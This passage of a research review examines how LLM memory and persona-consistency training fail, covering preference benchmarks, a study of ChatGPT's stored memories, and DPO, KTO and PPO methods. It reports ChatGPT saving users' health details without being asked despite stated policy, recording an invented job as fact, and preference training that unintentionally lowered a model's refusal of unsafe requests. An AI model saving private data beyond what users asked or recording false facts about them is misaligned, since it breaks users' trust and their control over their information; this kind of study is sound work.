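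Preferences also cause problems when no fact is in dispute. For example, a user who likes music with a strong beat may ask for something to fall asleep to. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents 953 test cases that pair a request with a stored preference. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate. The last column below gives results for requests with three to eight stored preferences, all of them irrelevant. A case counts as correct only if the model ignores every one.

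| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Several, all irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 12% |

These scores are poor, especially since the prompt told the models to judge whether each preference applied. Their written replies had the same bias, rarely neglecting a useful preference but often forcing in an irrelevant one. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5's results fit that conclusion, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score when it had a single preference to ignore. None of the four models is current, so the trend may not have continued.

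The proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, uses the wording of a request to decide how to apply a stored preference. For each way of using the preference, the model generates the request that a user who wanted that would have typed, then ranks the options by how close the generated request is to the real one. For example, someone who wanted a strong beat at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. The model also ranks the options by how plausible they are given the stored preferences, adds the two ranks and chooses the option with the lowest total.

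On the benchmark's cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of replies that handled every preference correctly from 1.3% to 24.0%. The researchers also report that it resolved about 80% of failures collected from a large commercial assistant. But an ordinary prompt already handled 48% of those cases correctly, and RP-Reasoner handled 73%, so the 25-point gain is a fairer measure of what it adds. A prompt that only reminded the model to judge relevance handled 13%. Like the warning in *MemSyco-Bench*, this result suggests that general advice about memory is a poor substitute for working out what a particular request calls for.

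### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

All of these users are invented, and most of them state their facts more plainly than real people do. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about real users. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The 80 participants, regular ChatGPT users recruited through the survey platform Prolific, requested their data and donated it to the researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three quarters were men.

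In these records, ChatGPT saves a memory by sending a note to an internal tool called "bio". The researchers searched for those notes and found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants, together with the message that prompted each one. Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember, save or forget something, and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked.

The count depends on a search for set phrases, and the examples given are all in English, although about 60% of participants lived in Europe. The search could have missed requests that were indirect or in Italian, for example. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.6% of 7,051 memory updates. Even if both studies missed half of the requests, ChatGPT would have made more than 90% of the entries without being asked.

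For hallucination, it matters more whether the entries are true to what users said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories, so it doesn't show how many entries are accurate. A false entry can score highly because a long history contains most common words, and because the earlier memories it matches may also be wrong. It can even share most of its words with a message that means the opposite, as the false entry "Dislikes parrots" does with the message "I no longer dislike parrots". When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

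A second check is more useful. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Roughly one entry in eleven, or about 185 of the 2,050, had weak support or none. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 and agreed with the judge about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported entries may be correct. In one example, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The judge couldn't open the file, so it found no basis for the name.

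The weakly supported entries look more like real mistakes. A user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess, though the request could have been for a friend's party. Another asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer, apparently for a piece of fiction. ChatGPT made up a job and saved that the person was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. This is a real case of the problem HaluMem simulates with false details from the assistant.

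A well-grounded entry can still go out of date. The judge highly rated a memory that a user was preparing for a job interview, which was probably no longer true within a few weeks. The study measures how well entries were supported when they were saved. It can't show how often ChatGPT failed to save something important, whether it later corrected an entry, or how entries affected its replies. It also doesn't cover the newer background process that compiles memories from past chats, since the researchers counted only notes sent to the "bio" tool.

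Mistakes in this product's memory can concern sensitive matters. About 7% of entries contained information in a category that European law specially protects, most often health, and 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save such details unless asked. Just over half of the entries described the user's state of mind, mostly wishes and goals, but also feelings such as a fear of failure. Users may find it harder to judge whether an entry about their fears is right than to check a stored job title.

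### How many errors better replies could prevent

Xiang and colleagues checked how often models had the information they needed in four existing memory benchmarks. Systems answered wrongly without having retrieved enough evidence in 47–66% of all cases, and answered wrongly despite having enough in 6–14%. By these figures, the reply-writing model accounted for between 8% and 22% of the errors.

The proportions are reversed in *MemSyco-Bench* itself, where 61–62% of errors by Mem0, A-Mem and another system called LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Xiang and colleagues chose tasks in which using a memory is the hard part, so they were bound to find more errors of that kind. The older benchmarks mostly ask for stored facts, where the main difficulty is finding the entry. Neither set of tasks is a sample of what people ask an assistant, so these results don't show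 how errors divide in everyday use.

The results for changed preferences show the limits of training on replies most clearly. LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases, and Qwen3-8B answered 12% of those correctly. Training on replies could not supply the missing new preference. A-Mem retrieved both preferences in 99% of cases, but Qwen3-8B chose correctly only 24% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 73% with A-Mem, presumably from much the same entries, so a better model can often identify the current preference.

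Preference pairs are well suited to this second failure. The prompt would contain both entries with their dates, the preferred reply would use the new entry, and the rejected reply would use the old one. Mem0's results suggest that removing outdated preferences from memory would also help. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B was right 53% of the time when only the new preference reached the prompt and 26% of the time when both did.

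Extraction and updating happen outside the reply, but sometimes the model that writes the reply also does them. In the donated records, the same model writes the replies and the notes to the "bio" tool. Training could therefore change what ChatGPT saves if it scores the notes as well as the replies. A preference pair that differs only in the visible reply doesn't directly train the model to save "Joseph" instead of "Mark".

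## How preference optimisation is applied to persona facts

Takayama and colleagues illustrate their training method with a character whose persona includes "I have a cat" and "I like camping". The other speaker asks whether the character has pets. The preferred reply is "Yes. I have a very cute cat", and the rejected reply is "No. I have no pets". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses many such pairs to adjust the model's weights.

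### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare replies, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score, r(*x*, *y*). For a persona model, the prompt is the persona plus the conversation so far. Further training then raises the dialogue model's average score. But the reward model is only reliable for replies like those it learned from, so the training also penalises the dialogue model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The quantity to maximise is:

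average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to reply *y* for input *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The number β sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

The best possible model for this objective has a known formula:

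π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β) ÷ Z(*x*)

It starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Calculating Z(*x*) would mean summing over every possible reply, so nobody can use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged it to give the reward:

r(*x*, *y*) = β × log(π*(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β × log Z(*x*)

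Apart from the last term, a reply's reward depends only on how much more probable the reply is under the trained model than under the reference model. This implied reward replaces the separate reward model.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose. It gives the probability that someone prefers one reply to another as σ(difference in reward), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) turns any number into a probability. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the Z(*x*) term and it cancels out. Writing Δ for the log-ratio of a reply, which is the change in its log-probability since training began, the loss for one pair is:

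loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the cat reply by 1 and lowers that of the no-pets reply by 4. With β = 0.1, the implied rewards are +0.1 and −0.4, so they differ by 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is about 0.474.

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, because each preference pair then requires a smaller change. For the implied rewards to give the cat reply a 90% probability of being preferred, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22 when β is 0.1, but only by 4.4 when β is 0.5, the value Takayama and colleagues used.

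The gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change, pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The push is strongest when the implied rewards favour the rejected reply, and it weakens as they favour the preferred reply more clearly. In the cat example, the weight on this push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 of the maximum. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output can degenerate.

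### When both replies become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so very different outcomes can score the same:

| | Cat reply | No-pets reply | Difference in Δ | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | Δ = +1 (2.7 times as likely) | Δ = −4 (55 times less likely) | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | Δ = −2 (7 times less likely) | Δ = −7 (1,100 times less likely) | 5 | 0.474 |

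If both replies in a preference pair lose probability, other replies must gain it, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. This is harmless if the probability goes to "Yes, I've got a cat". But it could also go to "Yes, a dog called Rex", which invents a pet, and nothing in the pair discourages that reply.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

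They explain that a model represents each word as a vector, and DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. For longer replies, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. The higher the score of the training pairs, the more the probability of the preferred replies fell, while pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect, so "two brothers" and "two sisters" are not a risky pair just because they differ by one word.

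Preference optimisation can have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests by training it on pairs of its own replies. But in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar replies prevented the fall. A persona dataset has the same weakness wherever both replies in a pair are consistent with the persona.

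Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already very improbable reply moves probability from almost everything else to the output that was already most probable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this in a model with 410 million parameters. The log-probability of preferred replies fell by 11.9, that of rejected replies by 26.4 and that of unrelated ones by 27.6, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.9. The gap between preferred and rejected replies grew by 14.5, so the training succeeded by that measure. When they weakened the push on rejected replies that were already improbable, the gap grew by less, but the preferred replies became slightly more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also attributes the decline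 to easily rejected replies rather than to preference training as such.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one update on one pair works as intended, and suggests that displacement comes from training on many related replies at once. Such training may make displacement worse, but Razin and colleagues produced it with only one prompt, though over more than one update.

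In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the DPO loss itself. They prove that minimising this loss also solves a second optimisation problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only replies in the training data. At that problem's optimum, every reply in the data, including the preferred ones, keeps at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. The proof assumes that some reply outside the data has at least as high a reward. This is easy to satisfy for persona facts, since there are many good ways to mention, for example, owning a cat. They propose a different penalty, which reduced displacement in an 8-billion-parameter model and performed about as well as DPO.

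The probability of preferred replies rose in both Razin and colleagues' low-similarity pairs and Mouiche and Bahi's modified training, so a decline is not inevitable, although *MaPPO* (2025) cites an argument that it is. The size of the decline also depends on the length of training. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the average log-probability of preferred replies fell from −247 to −281 after 100 passes over the same 100 pairs, and to −308 after 1,000 passes. Takayama and colleagues made at most three passes over their data, so any fall may have been much smaller.

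It is also unclear how much harm displacement does in practice. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue, but Razin and colleagues think it may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that making rejected replies less likely may even help a model handle unfamiliar prompts. Researchers could test the effect on persona models by tracking the probability of the preferred replies and checking which replies become more likely when it falls. Afzoon and colleagues plot the gap between preferred and rejected replies and how often the preferred reply scores higher, but both measures can improve while the preferred replies become less likely.

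### What each kind of training signal teaches

These findings make preference pairs difficult to build. If the two replies are too similar, probability may shift to a third reply, but if the rejected reply is already very improbable, pushing it down further may do more harm than good. What the model learns about persona facts also depends on where the rejected reply came from. Here are some possible rejected replies to the question about pets, of which only the first comes from a study.

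| Source of the bad reply | Example | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Another speaker's persona | "No. I have no pets" | Don't contradict the persona |
| No persona | "I love animals! How about you?" | Use the persona |
| A low automatic score | A correct reply that is too long | Keep to the length limit |
| A single reply marked bad | "Yes, a cat called Milo" | Don't invent a name |

Takayama and colleagues fine-tuned a model on persona conversations, then generated rejected replies by having it answer each message with a persona taken at random from another conversation. The preferred reply was the human one in the dataset. During DPO, the prompt contained the true persona, so the model learned that a reply such as "No. I have no pets" was wrong for this character rather than wrong in general.

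Whether a pair teaches anything about contradiction depends on the random persona. If the true persona has a cat and the random one has no pets, the rejected reply contradicts the true persona. If the random persona belongs to a physician and the question is about work, the rejected reply may be "I'm a physician", which the true persona neither supports nor rules out, so the pair discourages a hallucination. If both personas have a cat, the pair penalises a good answer. Takayama and colleagues kept all the pairs and left filtering for future work. As in PAL, training also favours any details that crowdworkers invented in the preferred replies.

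Li and colleagues generated PAL's persona-free rejected replies from 6,500 examples held back from the first stage of training. Without a persona, the model can only evade the question or guess. Rejecting an evasive reply teaches it to use the stored facts. A guess might contradict the persona ("No pets"), hallucinate a detail ("I have two dogs") or happen to be right. The mix depends on what the model tends to make up without a persona. Because only the preferred human reply was written with access to the persona, these pairs could also encourage the model to over-use persona facts, though many of the human replies don't mention one, which should limit this.

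Afzoon and colleagues ranked replies by automatic scores. Six models answered 1,500 prompts from FoCus, a dataset of persona-based conversations. Each reply's total was the average of four scores for coherence and use of the persona, plus a bonus for the right length and format, with length counted double. They kept only the pairs whose totals clearly differed, about 9,000 in all. One of the four scores is the C.score, so contradictions lower the total, but an invented detail usually doesn't lower the C.score. A consistent reply can also rank below a less consistent one because it is too long. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary DPO on pairs in which only the preferred reply had a valid format, so those pairs did not directly concern persona facts.

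Their printed training formula also omits the reference model, and it applies the sigmoid function σ to the difference between the two replies' quality scores instead of the gap between their log-probabilities. The reward for widening that gap therefore does not shrink as the gap grows, so training could keep lowering the probability of rejected replies indefinitely. Their software may have used a more standard version of the formula.

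Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With equal weights for good and bad replies, the losses are:

good reply: 1 − σ(β × (Δ − z₀))

bad reply: 1 − σ(β × (z₀ − Δ))

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. If training makes good and bad replies alike more likely, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good replies.

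KTO gives a good reply its own target, which should discourage displacement, but the cat example suggests that this protection is weak. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the intended result gives losses of 0.475 for the cat reply and 0.401 for the no-pets reply, a total of 0.876. If both replies become less likely, as in the last row of the earlier table, the losses are 0.550 and 0.332, a total of 0.882. The total is only 0.006 higher, even though the cat reply is seven times less likely than before training. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both kinds of reply can lose probability if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is too high.

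KTO is useful for persona work because labellers can mark each reply on its own. A labeller could mark "I'm an only child" as bad because it contradicts the nurse's persona, and "The older one is a pilot" as bad because nothing supports it. Training on pairs would also require a better reply to the same message for each. Whether KTO discourages hallucination therefore depends entirely on the labels. Bad replies may be scarce, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples to compensate. With nine consistent replies for every inconsistent one, their rule would count each bad reply six to nine times as heavily as a good one. In their tests, KTO matched or beat DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, but they did not test persona facts.

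### Learning the style instead of the facts

Takayama and colleagues and Li and colleagues both built preference pairs in which a person always wrote the preferred reply and a model always wrote the rejected one. A model trained on these pairs can therefore lower the loss by learning to write like a crowdworker, without using the persona at all.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a clue can be. Suppose that a feature of style appears in a share p₁ of the preferred replies and a share p₂ of the rejected ones. If the two sources write independently, a rule that considers only this feature picks the preferred reply with accuracy:

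½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

If 70% of human replies ended in a question and 30% of the model's did, a rule that picked the reply ending in a question would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the cat. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the human and model replies would still differ in this way. A language model can also combine many such features, including some that matter only for certain topics.

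Curci and colleagues studied pairs in which a larger model always wrote the preferred reply and a smaller one the rejected reply, though the same formula applies whether people or models write the replies. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on these pairs, its average score on four general benchmarks fell by 0.1 points. Training on the original dataset, in which a judge model ranked replies from many models, raised the average by 4.8 points. The two datasets differ in both the variety of sources and the ranking method. In a separate test, using more models to write the replies, without a judge, partly closed the gap for most of the models they trained.

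SFT should narrow the difference between human and machine replies, since it trains the model to imitate the human ones. But DPO may mostly learn the remaining difference if most of the rejected replies are correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) met this problem in *Style-Debiased DPO* when training models to recall facts from documents. They paired a reference answer, labelled as preferred, with the model's own answer, labelled as rejected, but about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right. The persona equivalent is rejecting "Yes, I have a cat" in favour of "Yes. I have a very cute cat". Standard DPO did not improve accuracy in their experiments.

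Their remedy treats the difference between the two replies as a factual part plus a style part. A judge model finds the pairs that differ only in style, and training reverses the preference in those pairs. If a share *p* of pairs contains a real factual error, each reversed pair gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). With one factual pair for every two that differ only in style, the weight is ½, so the style effects cancel (1 − ½ − ½ = 0) and the factual signal remains. This improved accuracy, but it depends on the judge sorting the pairs correctly and on the style difference being about the same in every pair.

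It may be simpler to build pairs that differ less in style from the start. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) matched the style of accurate and inaccurate image descriptions after finding that DPO might otherwise learn to distinguish a model's own wording from GPT-4's corrections. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) generated rejected replies by removing only the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt, and discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem with using human-written refusals as preferred replies. The model assigned their wording low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Refusals that the model had written itself did not have these effects.

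One model could write both replies, the preferred one with the true persona and the rejected one with someone else's. Authorship would then no longer distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones, although someone would still have to check the preferred replies for invented facts. Takayama and colleagues tested a variant in which the model wrote the rejected replies with the true persona, so the pairs contrasted human and machine replies without deliberately introducing wrong facts. In a 13-billion-parameter model, this also reduced contradictions, though by less than swapping personas did. Some of the benefit of swapping may therefore come from training against the model's style, or against errors it makes even with the right persona.

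KTO can have the same problem if good and bad replies tend to come from different sources. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with KTO on recorded lines from three models, presumably labelled good or bad according to the judge's consistency scores. In open conversation, the judge had rated far more of Mistral's lines as consistent than Llama's, so a Mistral-like style was itself a sign that a line was good.

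### Scoring the model's own fresh replies

DPO and KTO normally learn from a fixed collection of replies. Even if the model wrote these replies, they become less typical of its output as it trains. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead has the model write new replies throughout training. A reward model, classifier or judge model scores them, and the update makes replies that score better than expected more likely. PPO limits the size of each update by "clipping", and most versions also penalise distance from the reference model.

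Abdulhai and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on whole simulated conversations, with the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts as the scores. After each round, they updated the weights and generated new conversations. Each line counts as one action, and the model writes it with the conversation so far as input. If the model has already claimed to come from the wrong state, that mistake is part of the input for its next line. The persona pairs built from PersonaChat always follow a conversation between two people, so a model trained on them gets no practice in recovering from its own errors.

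Training on fresh replies can also correct some of the problems that remain with fixed pairs. If probability shifts from the cat to "a dog called Rex", the model will start to produce that reply, and a judge can give it a low score. The same model writes every scored reply, so authorship no longer indicates which reply is better.

The score given to each response determines what the model learns. If the persona mentions only a cat, a judge that checks only for contradictions will accept an invented dog called Rex, because having a cat doesn't rule out having a dog. It will also accept "I love animals", so a model can get the top score by avoiding specific claims. In the PPO models that Takayama and colleagues trained for comparison, the score came from a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI, so any mistakes in its labels could affect which responses were rewarded.

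PPO also takes more computation, because the model has to keep generating replies, which then need scoring. Li and colleagues chose DPO for PAL partly to avoid this. But fresh replies don't explain every difference between the methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version of PPO that used only recorded replies, with a reward of +1 for preferred ones and −1 for rejected ones. It did as well as DPO in every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. A fair test of fresh replies would therefore keep the update rule and the scorer the same, and change only whether the replies are new or recorded.

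## Training experiments on single replies

In most training experiments on persona consistency, a model writes or chooses one reply to a conversation that people have already written, so researchers can test the same model on identical prompts before and after training. The models in the results below have at most 13 billion parameters, and the earliest are far smaller, so the findings may not carry over to current commercial systems.

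### Penalising contradictions before DPO

Several methods for penalising contradictions predate DPO. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network to reply to PersonaChat messages. An NLI classifier compared each reply with every persona line. The reward was the classifier's highest confidence in an entailment minus its highest confidence in a contradiction, so confidences of 0.90 and 0.05 gave a reward of 0.85. A second classifier was trained to distinguish human replies from the network's, and it rewarded replies that seemed human.

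| Training | Contradictions | Entailments | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.1% | 13.2% | 34.5 |
| With the NLI reward | 7.2% | 17.1% | 41.3 |
| With both rewards | 5.6% | 19.1% | 29.9 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human replies, so lower is better. The NLI reward alone reduced contradictions but made the language less natural and less varied, and the second reward corrected both problems. Entailments and contradictions were counted with a different classifier from the one used for the reward. But entailment took priority in the count, so a reply that matched one persona line and contradicted another counted as an entailment. Song and colleagues also asked people to judge consistency. The judges rated most of the sampled replies neutral, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

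Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used a similar reward to train a model based on the original GPT. Contradictions counted double, and further rewards for staying on topic, writing fluently and avoiding repetition kept the model from just reciting its persona. Measured by their classifier, entailments rose from 11.1% to 14.8%, but contradictions hardly changed, from 1.82% to 1.75%. Seven human judges labelled 100 replies from each model and put contradictions at 17.7% before this training and 14.0% after.

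The classifier's figures are percentages of all pairings of a reply with a persona line, while the judges' are percentages of replies. A persona has at most five lines, so 1.82% of pairings can involve at most about 9% of replies. The judges found contradictions at roughly twice that rate. Some contradictions require an inference, as when a character whose husband is adopted says "i'm not married yet". With only 100 replies per model, the judges' drop of under four points could be due to chance. The clearest effect of this training was to make the model restate its persona more often.

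*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) trains the model to assign lower probability to replies that people have labelled as contradictory, and reports fewer contradictions. Shea and Yu object that the method treats a reply that uses the persona as no better than a neutral one. It also penalises every word of a contradictory reply, although most of the words in "No, I'm an only child" are harmless. They warn that this can make replies incoherent.

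*Will I Sound Like Me?* leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters how it picks each word. An imagined listener considers three personas, the true one and two from other conversations, and estimates which of them the words so far suggest. Words that point to the true persona get a higher score:

score of a word ∝ (listener's probability for the true persona)^α × (model's probability for the word)

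Suppose the nurse has said "I have two", and the model gives "brothers" a probability of 0.2 and "sisters" 0.3. For simplicity, assume there is only one rival persona, equally likely so far, which would give them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3. The listener's probability for the true persona is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8 after "brothers" and 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5 after "sisters". With α = 2, "brothers" scores 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 and "sisters" scores 0.5² × 0.3 = 0.075, so the model now says "brothers".

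On the Dialogue NLI test, the first BlenderBot chose contradicting replies 19.6% of the time with this method, down from 42.4% without it. The method depends on the rival personas and on α. If a rival also has two brothers, the listener can't use that fact to tell the personas apart. When α was high, a character who builds houses and loves cats said that "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets".

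Shea and Yu returned to reinforcement learning, but trained on recorded replies instead of newly generated ones. They compared two ways of weighting their +1 and −1 examples. GOLD, an existing method, weights every reply by the probability the model currently gives it. VaRMI, their own method, gives every +1 reply full weight and uses GOLD's weighting only for the −1 replies. Thirty people chatted with each version and rated it from 1 to 5.

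| Version of BlenderBot 3 (3 billion parameters) | Contradicting choices | Rated consistency | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| GOLD | 19.9% | 4.23 | 2.72 |
| VaRMI | 20.3% | 3.99 | 3.35 |
| Newly generated replies, rewards as in Song and colleagues | 31.2% | not tested | not tested |

GOLD and VaRMI are indistinguishable on contradictions, but they differ in ways that measuring contradictions alone would not show. In conversation, several people complained that the GOLD version ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. GOLD also made both consistent and contradictory replies less probable, much like the displacement that can occur in DPO, while VaRMI made the consistent ones more probable.

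The last row is some evidence against Song and colleagues' rewards, which made no difference here. However, BlenderBot 3 chose its replies from a list, while Song and colleagues' network wrote its own.

### Contradicting choices before and after DPO

Takayama and colleagues report the most extensive DPO results. They fine-tuned six English models on PersonaChat, then trained them on pairs with swapped personas. The table shows what the models chose on the Dialogue NLI test.

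| Model | Parameters | Contradicting, SFT | Contradicting, DPO | Correct, SFT | Correct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.38 billion | 39.9% | 47.4% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 30.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 27.1% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 27.1% | 12.0% | 23.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 30.6% | 14.4% | 26.6% | 36.9% |
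| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 24.2% | 11.8% | 31.7% | 41.7% |

Choosing at random would produce about 32% contradictions, so several of these models were barely better than chance after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced contradicting choices by between a third and a little over half in the five larger models. These reductions are too large to be noise in a test of 542 items.

GPT-2 got worse. Takayama and colleagues suspected that its rejected replies were too poor to teach it much. When they trained it on rejected replies from Llama 2 13B instead, contradicting choices fell from 47.4% to 30.6%, which supports their explanation. However, the published results for GPT-2 with and without persona swapping are identical in all four categories of choice. One row is probably a copying error, so it is unclear which kind of training the 47.4% belongs to.

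They also had GPT-4o compare replies from randomly chosen pairs of models and pick the reply that was preferable and fulfilled the persona better. Llama 2 7B won 50% of its comparisons before DPO and 73% after. GPT-2's win rate also rose, from 4% to 18%, although it made more contradicting choices. GPT-4o was most likely responding to how natural the replies sounded rather than to contradictions.

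Human raters compared replies from only one model, the Japanese Sarashina2 with 13 billion parameters. Across 109 pairs, most of them judged by three or four raters, they preferred the DPO version 60% of the time and the fine-tuned version 27%, and called the rest a draw. Excluding draws, DPO won 69% of the time, the same share GPT-4o gave it. Like GPT-4o, the raters judged consistency and general appeal together, and nobody counted contradictions by hand.

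Takayama and colleagues conclude that DPO outperforms reinforcement learning, but their evidence is thin. When they trained Qwen2 1.5B using PPO with an NLI reward, it chose a contradicting reply 21.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% with DPO, a gap that could easily be chance. DPO picked the correct reply somewhat more often, and its win rate was four points higher. For GPT-2, PPO left contradictions unchanged at 39.7%, a better result than DPO's. They did not try PPO on any model larger than these two. A safer argument for DPO is that it needs no NLI labels, which are expensive to produce for each new language.

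### What the rejected replies contribute

To check how much persona swapping contributed, Takayama and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B on preference pairs whose rejected replies it had written with the correct persona. These pairs could teach the model a human style instead of persona facts.

| Llama 2 13B | Contradicting | Correct | Entailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.2% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
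| DPO, correct persona | 14.0% | 31.5% | 40.0% |
| DPO, swapped persona | 11.8% | 41.7% | 38.6% |

Training without any wrong personas produced about four fifths of the fall in contradictions. Swapping personas reduced contradictions by a further 2.2 points, which may be due to chance. Its clear benefit was a ten-point rise in the share of correct choices.

The model may still have learned more than style. People wrote every candidate in the test, so a preference for human-sounding replies gives little direct help in choosing among them. The model chose entailing replies more often, so it may have learned to favour replies that mention a persona fact. Style remains a more serious concern for the win rates, because GPT-4o and the human raters compared text that the models had written.

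Using human replies on both sides of a preference pair removes the difference between human and machine style. *MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025) did this with ConvAI2, preferring the real reply and rejecting a randomly selected one. Its consistency score adds up NLI labels, as the C.score does, but on a different scale.

| Model | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 18.83 | 21.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.36 | 18.57 |
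| Llama 3 8B | 16.46 | 17.35 |

The gains are consistent but modest, between 5% and 13%. A random reply is usually wrong because it doesn't fit the conversation. If someone asks about siblings, "I love pizza" is a bad answer whatever the persona, so most of these pairs can teach the model only relevance. The training was also light, with one pass over the data at a hundredth of the SFT learning rate.

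The smallest model here, Qwen2 0.5B, gained the most, although it is only slightly larger than GPT-2 medium. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-2's bad result. The two successful small models, Qwen2 0.5B and GPT-2 with Llama's replies, both learned from fluent rejected text.

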